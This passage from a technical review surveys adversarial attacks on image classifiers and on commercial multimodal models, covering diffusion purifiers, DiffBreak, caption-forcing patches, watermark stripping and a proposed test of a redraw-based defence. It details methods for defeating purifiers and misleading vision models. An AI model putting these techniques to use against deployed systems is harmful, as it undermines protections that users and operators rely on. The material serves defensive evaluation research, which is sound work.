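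In a related test on photographs containing text, the result for JPEG depended on which quality settings the attacks covered. The first attacks covered qualities from 60 to 95, while the defence used JPEG at quality 20. Adding an attack that covered qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 58.5%. Lin and colleagues also cite PRAC, an earlier study of web agents, in which JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimising the attack through the JPEG step raised the rate to 53.3%.

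### MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

The first generative purifiers predate practical diffusion models. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) passes each picture through an autoencoder trained on clean images, chosen at random from a collection so that an attacker cannot know which one to target. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own autoencoders and built images that defeated them. The same images defeated MagNet at least 99% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so hiding the weights and choosing an autoencoder at random gave almost no protection.

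PixelDefend uses a model that generates pictures one pixel at a time. It moves each colour value, within a small range, towards one that is more likely under the model. Its designers reported that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried, and argued that gradients through such a deep model would vanish. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the model by using BPDA, computing gradients as if PixelDefend returned its input unchanged. This cut the accuracy of PixelDefend alone to 9%. The approximation worked because PixelDefend is a form of restoration and returns a picture very close to its input.

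Defense-GAN comes closer to regeneration. It discards the input and returns the most similar picture that a generative network can produce from scratch:

G(x') = g(u*), where u* minimises ‖g(u) − x'‖²,

with g for the network and u for the list of numbers it draws from. Athalye and colleagues did less damage here. Their attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits, which left accuracy at 55%. But they also found pictures that g itself can produce and that the classifier mislabels. Even a perfect search for u* would return such a picture unchanged, so limiting the output to what a generator can draw does not guarantee the right label.

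### DiffPure and the first attacks on it

DiffPure's designers tested it with adaptive attacks, using the adjoint method, which recalculates the purifier's path backwards instead of storing it. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using a WideResNet classifier, a standard network for small images. The 71.29% mentioned earlier came from a larger WideResNet. According to Kang and colleagues, the best purifiers of other kinds reached about 65%.

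Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. This is a kind of BPDA with a substitute that resembles the real purifier, and it lowered the larger classifier's accuracy by about 20 points. They also proposed an improved purifier, but Räber and colleagues object that they tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. In a small test at 8/255 on ImageNet, Räber and colleagues reduced the improved purifier's accuracy to about 20%.

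DiffAttack, from Kang and colleagues, combines their memory-saving gradients with a second goal. Besides raising the classifier's loss, it pushes the denoising process off course:

L = L_cls + λ · E_t[ α(t) · d(x_t, x̂_t) ].

Here x_t is the image after t steps of adding noise, x̂_t is the image at the same noise level during denoising, d is the distance between them, and α(t) and λ are weights. The extra term applies throughout the process, so part of the gradient signal passes through fewer layers. DiffAttack cut accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% with the smaller classifier and from 71.29% to 45.31% with the larger one. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 and ResNet-50, it cut accuracy from 40.93% to 28.13%.

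DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy in the same CIFAR-10 tests against Square Attack and SPSA, which use only queries. High accuracy against query attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who has gradients.

Later work suggests that the extra term was not the reason for DiffAttack's success, and that plain gradient attacks do well when the gradients are calculated correctly. Kassis and colleagues reran DiffAttack on ImageNet with their own corrected gradients and a DeiT-S classifier, a vision transformer. When the label came from a majority vote over several purifications, DiffPure kept 42.21% accuracy with the term and 32.81% without it.

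### Why substituting the unchanged input fails for diffusion

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain why the shortcut that broke PixelDefend, treating the purifier as "no change" in the backward pass, is weak against diffusion models. When they compared purifiers on clean pictures, blurring and JPEG returned something close to the input, so the shortcut is nearly right for them. Diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

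Adversarial examples built on one simple diffusion purifier, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, also fooled systems that used other purifiers. Examples made with BPDA, which treated the purifier's output as equal to its input when computing gradients, fooled the system with JPEG 54.2% of the time and the system with DiffPure 15.8% of the time. PGD with true gradients through the simple purifier, which takes three denoising steps, raised these rates to 82.2% and 63.6%. The attacker had no access to the purifiers under attack, although every system used the same classifier. Keeping a purifier's weights secret therefore offers limited protection.

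The mismatch should be worse for an imitator. If the new picture shows the golf ball 20 pixels further left, the gradient at each point of the drawing corresponds to a different part of the photograph. An evaluator who uses this form of BPDA on a regenerating defence will probably get a high robustness score that is very weak evidence that the defence works.

### DiffBreak and the gradient through the diffusion model

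The usual argument for diffusion purifiers is that they return natural images. Kassis and colleagues quote a formula for the probability that a purifier turns x' into a particular picture x̂:

Pr(x̂ | x') ∝ p(x̂) · exp( −ᾱ‖x̂ − x'‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)) ),

where p(x̂) is how common x̂ is among natural images and ᾱ depends on the amount of noise, as before. Likely outputs are both natural and close to the input. Adversarial examples are not natural images, so the purifier should almost never return one.

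The formula holds only if the denoising network estimates natural images perfectly. Kassis and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when an attacker follows the full gradient through a real network. The proof has four steps:

1. The attacker wants to raise the chance of a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's random outputs.
2. This average can be rewritten as one over every possible sequence of intermediate images.
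3. Because the functions involved are smooth, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients.
4. Each of those gradients passes through every use of the denoising network.

In the theorem, the network behaves at each step as if its weights were a function of the picture, θᵗ(x'), although the stored weights never change. The attacker chooses x' so that these effective weights maximise the chance of a wrong label, which means the purifier can itself produce the misleading image. The theorem does not give a figure for how often this succeeds, which depends on the network and the limit on the perturbation.

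Kassis and colleagues also found errors in earlier attack programs. Some calculated the backward pass at slightly different time steps from the forward pass because of rounding. Others did not reuse the forward pass's random noise in the backward pass, which matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on that noise. The most serious error was in attacks on guided purifiers, which pull the image towards the input during denoising. The pull is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default.

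MimicDiffusion is the closest of these purifiers to regeneration. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so no original pixel passes directly into the output, but an attack can still work through the guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy under a majority vote over 128 purifications fell to 25.78%, and only 2.73% of pictures got the right label every time. MimicDiffusion did worse than DiffPure.

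### Submitting the same picture again

Resubmitting a picture can help an attacker against a randomised purifier, just as it can against an imitator. With an independent 6% failure rate per purification, the chance of at least one wrong label in ten attempts is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

If every picture had the same 6% chance of failing on each independent attempt, about 46% would fail at least once in ten attempts. In practice, some pictures fail more often than others. If picture i fails at rate pᵢ, the expected share of pictures that fail at least once in N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. Suppose a tenth of the pictures fail 60% of the time and the others never fail. The average failure rate is still 6%, but only about 10% of pictures fail at least once in ten attempts. At that average rate, an attacker who keeps submitting the same pictures can therefore expect to succeed on at most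 about 46% of them in ten attempts.

The attacker can also change the picture between attempts, and then 46% is no longer a ceiling. Kassis and colleagues score this stricter case with a measure they call worst-case robustness:

1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾,

where S is the number of pictures and Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is 1 if purification i of picture j leads to a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. They purified each picture ten times at every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and counted a single wrong label as a success. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.19%. With the guided purifier GDMP, it was 7.03%.

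How many attempts an attacker can realistically make depends on the system. A login page can block someone after ten failed attempts, but a spam filter may be unable to detect that the same sender has tried a hundred versions of an image. A builder should decide how many attempts an attacker gets and report accuracy for that number.

A majority vote over several purifications removes much of the attacker's advantage from a single lucky one. DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy with a vote over ten copies, more than twice its worst-case score, and GDMP kept 16.8%. Voting cannot help once the attack makes the defense fail on an image well over half the time.

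Both the scoring and the gradients affected these results. With the vote, BPDA left DiffPure at 72.27% accuracy, nearly 33 points higher than full gradients did. When Kassis and colleagues used the older scoring, which purifies the final picture once, corrected gradients left DiffPure at 48.05%, about the same as DiffAttack had. That attack took only ten steps. Each test used 256 pictures, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

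### Broad, smooth changes that survive the noise

PGD changes each colour value separately, and neighbouring pixels often move in opposite directions. A purifier's noise and denoising can smooth out such fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes whole areas together. It adds a change δ to the picture and passes the result through a chain of filters, F, each of which replaces a pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own set of weights, and the attack adjusts these weights and δ together to minimise

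P_y(F(x + δ)) + c · max{ LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 }.

P_y is the probability that the system gives the correct label, averaged over many purifications. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features in a neural network. The second term is zero as long as this difference stays below 0.05, a threshold that earlier studies used for changes people do not notice. The constant c sets the penalty for exceeding it.

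The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.00% for all three classifiers, even with a majority vote over eight purifications. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%. On CIFAR-10, where the vote covered 128 purifications, the highest accuracy for either purifier was 3.13%.

The next table collects the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The last row has a different limit from the others, which all use 8/255.

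| Attack | When a picture counts as correctly labelled | Smaller WideResNet | Larger WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | one purification is right | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | one purification is right | – | 51.13% |
| DiffAttack | one purification is right | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| DiffBreak | all 20 purifications of the final picture are right | 30.86% | – |
| DiffBreak | all ten are right at every step | – | 17.19% |
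| DiffBreak | the majority of ten is right | – | 39.45% |
| DiffBreak, smooth changes | the majority of 128 is right | 2.73% | 3.13% |

Part of the fall in the last row may come from the looser limit, since the LPIPS threshold allows some pixels to change by more than 8/255 if the picture still looks similar. In their transfer experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this attack with the threshold cut to 0.0258, the distance their own PGD attack produced at 4/255. This version fooled DiffPure 53.0% of the time, less often than PGD did. But a real attacker has no reason to keep to a limit on each colour value, so a builder needs to test both kinds of change.

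### Whether realistic pictures are harder to attack

Räber and colleagues found a property that does make attacks harder. CRDR has a setting that controls how realistic its output looks. At high realism it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed the original. They attacked both settings on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with full gradients and a limit of 4/255:

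| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Realism also improves clean accuracy, which accounts for some of the gap but not all of it. After 400 steps, the high-realism version keeps about 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. The table also shows that short attacks can overstate robustness. The high-realism version looks nearly twice as robust after ten steps, the number used in most of the paper's tests, as it does after 400.

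The authors argue that realism protects the classifier rather than merely spoiling the gradients. Their main evidence is that accuracy falls to 1.30% when the perturbation limit rises to 16/255. This shows that the gradients can still guide an attack, but not that the attack finds every perturbation within 4/255 that fools the classifier. They also found the loss around an attacked picture to be about six times rougher with CRDR than without a defence, at both settings. The gradients are therefore probably somewhat unreliable in both cases, but realism does not make them worse.

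Räber and colleagues suggest that a perfectly realistic purifier would be an ideal defence, because all its outputs would be natural images. The Defense-GAN result casts doubt on this, since a natural image can still show the wrong object. Diffusion models also produce very realistic images, yet DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two diffusion purifiers to almost zero.

### TARO's claim to resist DiffBreak

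In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the smooth-change attack on CIFAR-10. Two standard diffusion purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, scored 0.0%, while the paper's own method scored 90.10%.

TARO adjusts the incoming picture gradually. In each round it adds a little noise to one copy and more noise to another, and denoises both. The lightly noised copy, u_f, keeps more detail, and the heavily noised one, u_c, keeps less of the attack. TARO then moves the picture towards

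u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

With γ = 1 the target is u_f, and larger values exaggerate the detail that u_f has and u_c lacks. γ = 1.5 worked best against PGD with a limit on the change to each colour value. At γ = 3, accuracy under attack fell from 87.04% to 55.79%.

The 90.10% comes from a variant, TARO-2-AA, that includes a second model trained to recognise perturbations from known attacks, so the defender needs examples of attacks in advance. The test used only 64 pictures, run three times, and with that many pictures the 95% interval for a score of about 90% is roughly 80% to 95%. AAOpt, an older method with the same kind of second model, scored 85.41%, so the test does not clearly show which method is better.

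The other tests give a stronger reason for caution. Plain TARO, without the second model, scored 88.27% under PGD when the attacker used a single step to approximate the gradient through TARO's many rounds. It scored 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the full procedure. The attacks differ in more than their gradients, and the second test used only 128 pictures, but the 17-point fall resembles the early history of DiffPure. TARO-2-AA did better, scoring 87.50%. Its accuracy was 92.49% under attack with BPDA and 92.88% on clean pictures, which mainly shows that this form of BPDA barely affected it.

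Wesego and Rooshenas checked whether TARO blocks gradients, which it could do because it treats its target as fixed in each round. Removing this feature lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points. The claim that TARO resists DiffBreak is therefore plausible, but the evidence comes from TARO's own designers, and DiffPure's 71.29% also came from an adaptive test by its designers.

### Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

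RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers, and its leading models use adversarial training. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) added a filtering step to such models and reported accuracies under AutoAttack of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. Later entries may score higher. Evaluated with corrected gradients and a majority vote, DiffPure keeps 39.45% and about 30–33% on the same datasets under the same limits. The adversarially trained models are also deterministic, so resubmitting the same image does not help an attacker.

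The gap is smaller with older models and weaker attacks. Using the smaller WideResNet, Wesego and Rooshenas list accuracy under PGD as 66.01% for an adversarially trained network from 2021 and 51.25% for DiffPure. DiffPure does less harm to accuracy on clean images, scoring 91.41% against the trained network's 87.51%. TARO's reported scores would put it ahead of every model mentioned here if they hold up under further attacks.

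Combining a purifier with adversarial training did not stop attacks that make broad, smooth changes. Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and their smooth-change attack reduced accuracy to 0.78%. The combination may not help against ordinary perturbations either. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 of the top models on RobustBench, and accuracy fell for all of them.

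## Testing with attacks on the model that does the imitating

An attacker without ChatGPT's weights may still be able to change what it recognises in a photograph. If ChatGPT mistakes a church for a gas pump, it draws a gas pump. The classifier then correctly labels the drawing as a gas pump, so the photograph of the church gets the wrong label.

There is no known attack of this kind on the imitation game, but several teams have attacked the kind of model it relies on, and one has measured how well image generators remove perturbations.

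### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. They chose a target picture for each photograph and altered the photograph until three surrogate models gave parts of it encodings close to those of the target. The surrogates were versions of CLIP, a family of image encoders with public weights, trained to match pictures with captions. The attack needed no queries to the commercial models.

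To score the attack, the team had each commercial model describe both the altered photograph and the target. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and 37% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

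Those results depend heavily on the size of the perturbation:

| Limit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The middle row has the same limit as the imitation-game test. ChatGPT probably ran on GPT-4o when Chang and colleagues did their experiments, so the 82% is worrying for their method.

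But a similarity of 0.3 is a loose standard. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each target, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in GPT-4o's description. At 8/255, at least one keyword appeared for 74% of pictures, at least half for 50%, and all of them for 12%. A description that matches some keywords can still mention the original object, so the imitator might draw that object instead of the target.

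In another respect the measure is too strict. An attacker who only wants the classifier to make a mistake doesn't need the target's description. Any wrong object will do, and even a vague description may be enough. When older attacks failed to produce the target, the commercial models often described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract", and an imitator can't draw a convincing church from those words.

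Reasoning did not protect the models. The attack worked on 35% of pictures for the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 and 37% for the ordinary one. Li and colleagues suggest that the two versions have similar vision components and that reasoning happens only in text. If so, the imitation-game prompt, which tells ChatGPT to look closely and work in stages, may not help either when the features ChatGPT works from already resemble those of a different object.

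### Results on 2026 models

Later attacks also work on newer models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs per model. The strongest earlier attack averaged 21.5 percentage points lower. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack raised the success rate from 25.0% to 55.7%.

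Updating the model does not necessarily make it harder to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), one attack succeeded on 69.2% of pictures against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

An attacker may be able to compute one perturbation and add it to every picture they submit. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation per target that works on many pictures. On photographs not used to compute the perturbation, the attack succeeded 61.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 56.7% with Gemini 2.0.

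All these rates depend on the threshold for success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a similarity threshold of 0.9, which requires the two descriptions to nearly agree. At that threshold, its best attack succeeded on only 3.3% of pictures for GPT-5.2 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the average similarity was 0.43 and 0.61. Most of the attacked pictures evidently produced descriptions that only partly resembled the target's. A test of the imitation game would instead need to measure how often the main object in the new drawing is wrong, which none of these papers reports.

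### Attacks that survive purification or force a caption

Putting a diffusion purifier in front of the imitator might protect it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the purifier DiffPure reduced the success of visual prompt injections to 0%, but those attacks were not designed to survive it.

*PureProof*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, presents an attack designed to work against a purifier, the model that regenerates the image. To compute the perturbation, the attack adds noise to the picture, uses a surrogate diffusion model to estimate the clean picture in one step, and moves that estimate towards the target. This avoids the long and unstable calculation through every denoising step. The attacker does not need access to the purifier or the vision-language model.

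The attack outperformed an adapted version of DiffGrad, a tool for calculating gradients through diffusion purifiers. With DiffPure in place, CLIP similarity to the target on LLaVA-1.5 was 0.60 for the attack and 0.50 for adapted DiffGrad. On Qwen3-VL, a newer open model, the scores were 0.45 and 0.36. CLIP similarity does not measure how many pictures the model misdescribed.

The supplement to *PureProof* also gives examples from GPT-5, which described a clean photograph as a green chameleon on a leaf and the attacked version as a bathroom sink area. It still described a bathroom sink after DiffPure had processed the attacked picture. An imitator that received the purified picture might well draw the sink. A few chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that putting a purifier in front of the imitator doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

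*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes an attack that uses full access to BLIP, the captioning model in the LGAP purifier. Changing seven small patches, about 1.2% of the picture, made BLIP include a chosen word in its caption for 94% to 96% of test images, depending on the type of word. With three patches, the average success rate for ordinary words such as "balloon" and "cake" was 52%. The same patches could be reused across pictures, and computing them took only 20 photographs.

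This confirms the concern that led Lei and colleagues to avoid captions in their purifier. It also applies to anyone who runs an imitator with public weights. The evidence for closed models is much weaker, because Parekh tested each word on only 50 images and tried the patches only on BLIP.

### When the perturbation is the protection

Some evidence points the other way. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations that owners add to their pictures to prevent misuse. Some act as hidden watermarks, while others interfere with software that edits faces or copies an artist's style. Here the owner is the defender and the person who runs the generator is the attacker. But the owner has the same technical problem as someone attacking the imitation game, since both need a perturbation that still works after a generative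 model redraws the picture.

Pleimling and colleagues used four open diffusion models and GPT-4o with simple prompts such as "Denoise the image". In eight case studies, they weakened all six protection schemes they tried. The table gives the main results for five of them.

| Scheme | Purpose | Model used | Protection still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | blocks face editing | Stable Diffusion 3 | 22% |
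| PRC | watermark | FLUX | 26% |
| SIREN | reveals use in training a model | FLUX | 2% |
| VINE | watermark | FLUX | 88% |
| Tree-Ring | watermark | GPT-4o | 68% |

Without regeneration, each figure would be 100%. Stripping was far from complete for VINE and Tree-Ring. Ordinary blurring removed UnGANable's protection from 63% of the pictures, so that scheme was weak to begin with.

The diffusion models added noise to the input and denoised it instead of drawing a new picture from scratch, so they were closer to DiffPure than to the imitation game. More noise removed more of the protection. Detection of the PRC watermark fell from 98% of pictures to 26% and then to 0.2% as the noise setting rose from 0.05 to 0.15 and then to 0.25. FLUX removed the watermark less often without a prompt, leaving it detectable in 42% of pictures instead of 26%.

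GPT-4o is the nearest equivalent to an imitator in this study, but it was tested in only five of the case studies, and in two of those it was given only pictures on which an open model had failed. On the 100 hardest PRC pictures, it cut detection to 1%. On UnGANable, it raised the overall rate of recovered faces only from 77.8% to 78.6%. That test counts a redrawn face as a failure if it no longer matches the person, so GPT-4o may have removed the perturbation but also altered the face.

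Most of these perturbations were equivalent to fixed attacks, because their designers had not accounted for the generators. Pleimling and colleagues therefore tried twice to include the generator when creating perturbations, so that the perturbations would survive regeneration.

For UnGANable, they ran the picture through SDXL, an open diffusion model, after every step of the calculation. Of 17 pictures from which regeneration had already removed the ordinary protection, only three kept the new protection. The loss stopped improving after four steps, which suggests that the search broke down, so a suitable perturbation may still exist. Their formula also requires the *regenerated* picture to stay within the perturbation limit, whereas an attacker on the imitation game only needs the submitted photograph to look normal.

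Pleimling and colleagues included FLUX when training the network that adds SIREN's protective mark. Detection fell from 99.1% to 0%, but they used a detector trained on the ordinary marks, which might have missed a new kind of mark even if one had survived. The training loss also rose over time, and they conclude that FLUX had disrupted the training.

Neither attempt is nearly as thorough as the adaptive attacks on diffusion purifiers, which average over many random runs and check that their gradients are correct. The two attempts show that adding a generator to an existing method can make that method fail, but they provide little evidence of what a purpose-built attack could do.

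VINE held up best because it stores its watermark in the low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across large areas. Its designers chose these because editing and regeneration mostly remove fine patterns. A generator that smooths away speckle may keep a gradual shift in brightness as part of the scene. DiffBreak's successful attack on purifiers used smooth changes in a similar way. However, VINE's changes were concentrated near the edges of the picture, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture and resizing the rest cut detection to 6.6%. Pleimling and colleagues still consider low frequencies a promising direction for more robust protection, and an evaluator should include low-frequency changes in any test of an imitator.

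The two sets of findings are compatible. GPT-4o can discard a watermark because the watermark is unrelated to what it recognises in the picture, but the transfer attacks are designed to change what it recognises. A generator that ignores every irrelevant pattern may still draw the wrong object if the perturbation looks like that object to its vision component.

### MirrorCheck: comparing the drawing with the input

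Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, use a text-only imitator to detect attacks instead of repairing pictures. Of the defences with a published adaptive test, theirs is the closest to the imitation game. It works as follows:

1. The model under protection describes the incoming picture. If it is a classifier, it returns a label.
2. A text-to-image model draws a new picture from those words alone.
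3. One or more image encoders turn both pictures into embeddings.
4. The program averages the cosine similarity of the two embeddings over the encoders, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

Write t for the description, G for the generator and E₁ to Eₙ for the encoders. The average is

S = (1/n) · Σₖ cos( Eₖ(x'), Eₖ(G(t)) ).

If an attack makes the model describe a photo of a church as a gas pump, G draws a gas pump, and S should be low because the photo still shows a church. A randomised version of MirrorCheck picks the generator and encoders at random for each picture and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

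In the fixed tests, half of the 2,000 pictures were attacked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The randomised version was right between 62% and 99% of the time for vision-language models. It did worst on MiniGPT-4 and best on UniDiffuser and BLIP-2. For ordinary classifiers the range was 72% to 86%.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. With BLIP-2 and one of the attacks, the basic version with five encoders flagged 89.1% of attacked pictures but also 11.1% of clean ones. If one picture in 1,000 were attacked, this version would raise about 125 false alarms for every attack it caught. A higher similarity on clean pictures or a lower threshold would reduce the false alarms, but lowering the threshold would let more attacks through.

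In one of the fixed results, where the program compared pictures with a single CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, attacked pictures given to UniDiffuser scored higher than clean ones (0.81 against 0.75), and the detector was right only 37% of the time. This was probably because the attack had used the same encoder as its surrogate. It had already moved the photograph's embedding towards the target, so a drawing of the target scored as a good match. Li and colleagues also used CLIP surrogates, so their attack might partly evade such a check without being designed to.

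For the main adaptive test, Fares and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. The attacker looks for a perturbation that minimises

L(x + δ) + λ · E[1 − S], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here L is low when the model gives the description the attacker wants, and λ sets the weight on avoiding detection. E averages over the random choices and noise, as in EOT. Gradients can't pass through words, so the team trained a small network to convert the captioning model's internal features into the features that guide the generator. The attack uses the real words in the forward pass and this network in the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA.

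Against attacks with a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps, MirrorCheck's accuracy stayed above 98% when it used seven or more encoders. It was 71% with a single encoder and the most noise. But the test used only ten photograph-target pairs, run three times, and even a perfect score on ten independent pictures would have a 95% confidence interval starting at 72%.

The appendix describes a second adaptive attack that uses a different loss, and the defence does much worse against it. The table shows MirrorCheck's accuracy when the attacker knew every encoder in use.

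| Encoders in use | Without noise in the weights | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |

If this test also used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the accuracy in the top row is no better than guessing. Hiding the encoder from the attacker raised the single-encoder detector's accuracy to 90%. Fares and colleagues describe detection as still high when the attacker has full knowledge, but a builder should plan for the lower figures.

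Avoiding detection made the attack less effective, reducing the similarity between the model's description and the one the attacker wanted from 0.73 under an ordinary transfer attack to between 0.60 and 0.67. Fares and colleagues argue that the attacker faces conflicting demands, because the picture has to produce a false description and also match an image generated from that description. These demands conflict if the encoders represent pictures roughly as people perceive them, but the conflict is weaker if a perturbation can mislead the captioning model and the encoders in the same direction.

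The comparison would be easy to add to the imitation game, which already has both the photograph and the drawing. It could catch a church that came back as a gas pump. It would probably miss a malamute that came back as a husky, because two pictures of malamutes may differ just as much. In MirrorCheck, the whole process took about 15 seconds per picture, including ten for the comparison. Drawing in fewer steps reduced the total to 1.2 seconds but made detection slightly worse.

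### Wrong descriptions and wrong drawings

To defeat the imitation game, a perturbation has to survive several stages. Let m be the chance that the new drawing shows the object the attacker wants, and b the chance that the classifier labels such a drawing as that object. The attack then gets the label it wants with probability

m · b.

With invented figures of 30% for m and 95% for b, the attack works 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of the time. A good classifier makes b high, so improving the classifier does not help the defender here. The defender can reduce only m, which depends on the imitator.

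The caption attacks do not measure m. On the text route, a false description leads to a false drawing only if it gets the main object wrong and the generator follows it. On the image-feature route, the generator also receives features of the photograph, which might correct a false description or spoil a true one. An evaluator should therefore record the description, the drawing and the label for each attacked picture:

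| Description | Drawing | Label | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | the chat model misread the photograph |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | misleading image features, or a drawing error |
| Right | Right | Wrong | the classifier misread a correct drawing |
| Wrong | Right | Right | image features made up for a false description |

Each cause has a different remedy. A better vision model may help with the errors in the top row, and removing the image features might prevent some of the errors in the second row. If the classifier misreads correct drawings just as often when the photographs are clean, the attack did not cause those errors.

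### A test of the imitation game itself

The missing test needs an attacker who knows that a model will redraw the picture. An evaluator could start with 200 photographs from groups of similar classes and choose two target classes for each, such as a husky and a church for a photograph of a malamute. Attacks aimed at the similar class would show whether small errors are easy to cause, and attacks aimed at the distant one would show whether the attacker has real control over the drawing. Because results change a lot with the size of the perturbation, the test should cover limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. People should also label the attacked photographs to check that they still show the original object.

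Four kinds of attack would cover increasing amounts of effort:

| Attack | What the evaluator uses |
|---|---|
| Fixed | the classifier's gradients only, as in the published test |
| Encoder transfer | several open image encoders |
| Pipeline transfer | an open captioning model and generator, followed by the real classifier |
| Queries | the best transferred pictures, improved with up to 100 attempts on the real system |

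The pipeline attack is the closest substitute for full gradients. A converter from captioning features to generator features, like MirrorCheck's, may offer a way past the text step. Unless the real system's route is known, the evaluator should build two open pipelines, one in which the generator receives only text and one in which it also receives image features. Both transfer attacks should include broad, smooth changes as well as changes to individual pixels. The evaluator should leave at least one open model out of the attack calculation and use it to check whether the perturbations transfer at all before paying to test a commercial model.

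Improving one target's 200 pictures at one limit would take up to 20,000 drawings, which would cost up to about $1,060 at GPT Image 2's medium-quality price of $0.053 each. An attack that started from random candidates instead of transferred pictures and needed 40,000 attempts would cost about $2,120 for a single photograph.

The query budget should count requests to the defended system separately from requests made to the imitating model elsewhere. If the imitator is a public chatbot, an attacker can open an ordinary account, upload altered photographs and read the descriptions. Allowing only ten attempts on the defended system does not limit this search, and descriptions cost much less than drawings. On the text route, the attacker may only need to find an altered photograph that the chatbot describes falsely.

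For the final score, the imitator should draw each attacked photograph five times, each in a fresh session. The evaluator must not reuse drawings from the search, because the search keeps those that happened to fail, and counting them would overstate the attack's success rate. The report should give the attack's average success rate over single drawings, its success rate against a majority vote of the five, and the share of photographs that fail at least once.

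The main measure should be the classifier's final label. A wrong label counts as an error, and the attacker's chosen label counts separately as a targeted success. People who have not seen the originals should name the object in a sample of the drawings, which gives an estimate of m. Testers can also report the similarity between captions, but it should not decide whether an attack succeeded. With 200 photographs and one drawing of each, a success rate of 28.5% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

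Even harmless pictures can trigger refusals. When Pleimling and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 harmless watermarked pictures, its moderation system blocked nine as unsafe. If an attacker can provoke refusals, a system that sends refused pictures to human reviewers could soon give them more than they can handle.

The test also needs several controls on the same photographs:

- Redraw the clean versions, to find out how often the system fails without an attack.
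- Add random noise of the same size, to check whether the perturbation does more than ordinary damage.
- Ask the chatbot for a label directly, to see whether drawing adds any protection.
- Attack the open pipeline with a much larger limit. Success should rise towards 100%, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

The last control would have helped to interpret the failed attempt with UnGANable, where the loss stopped improving almost at once.

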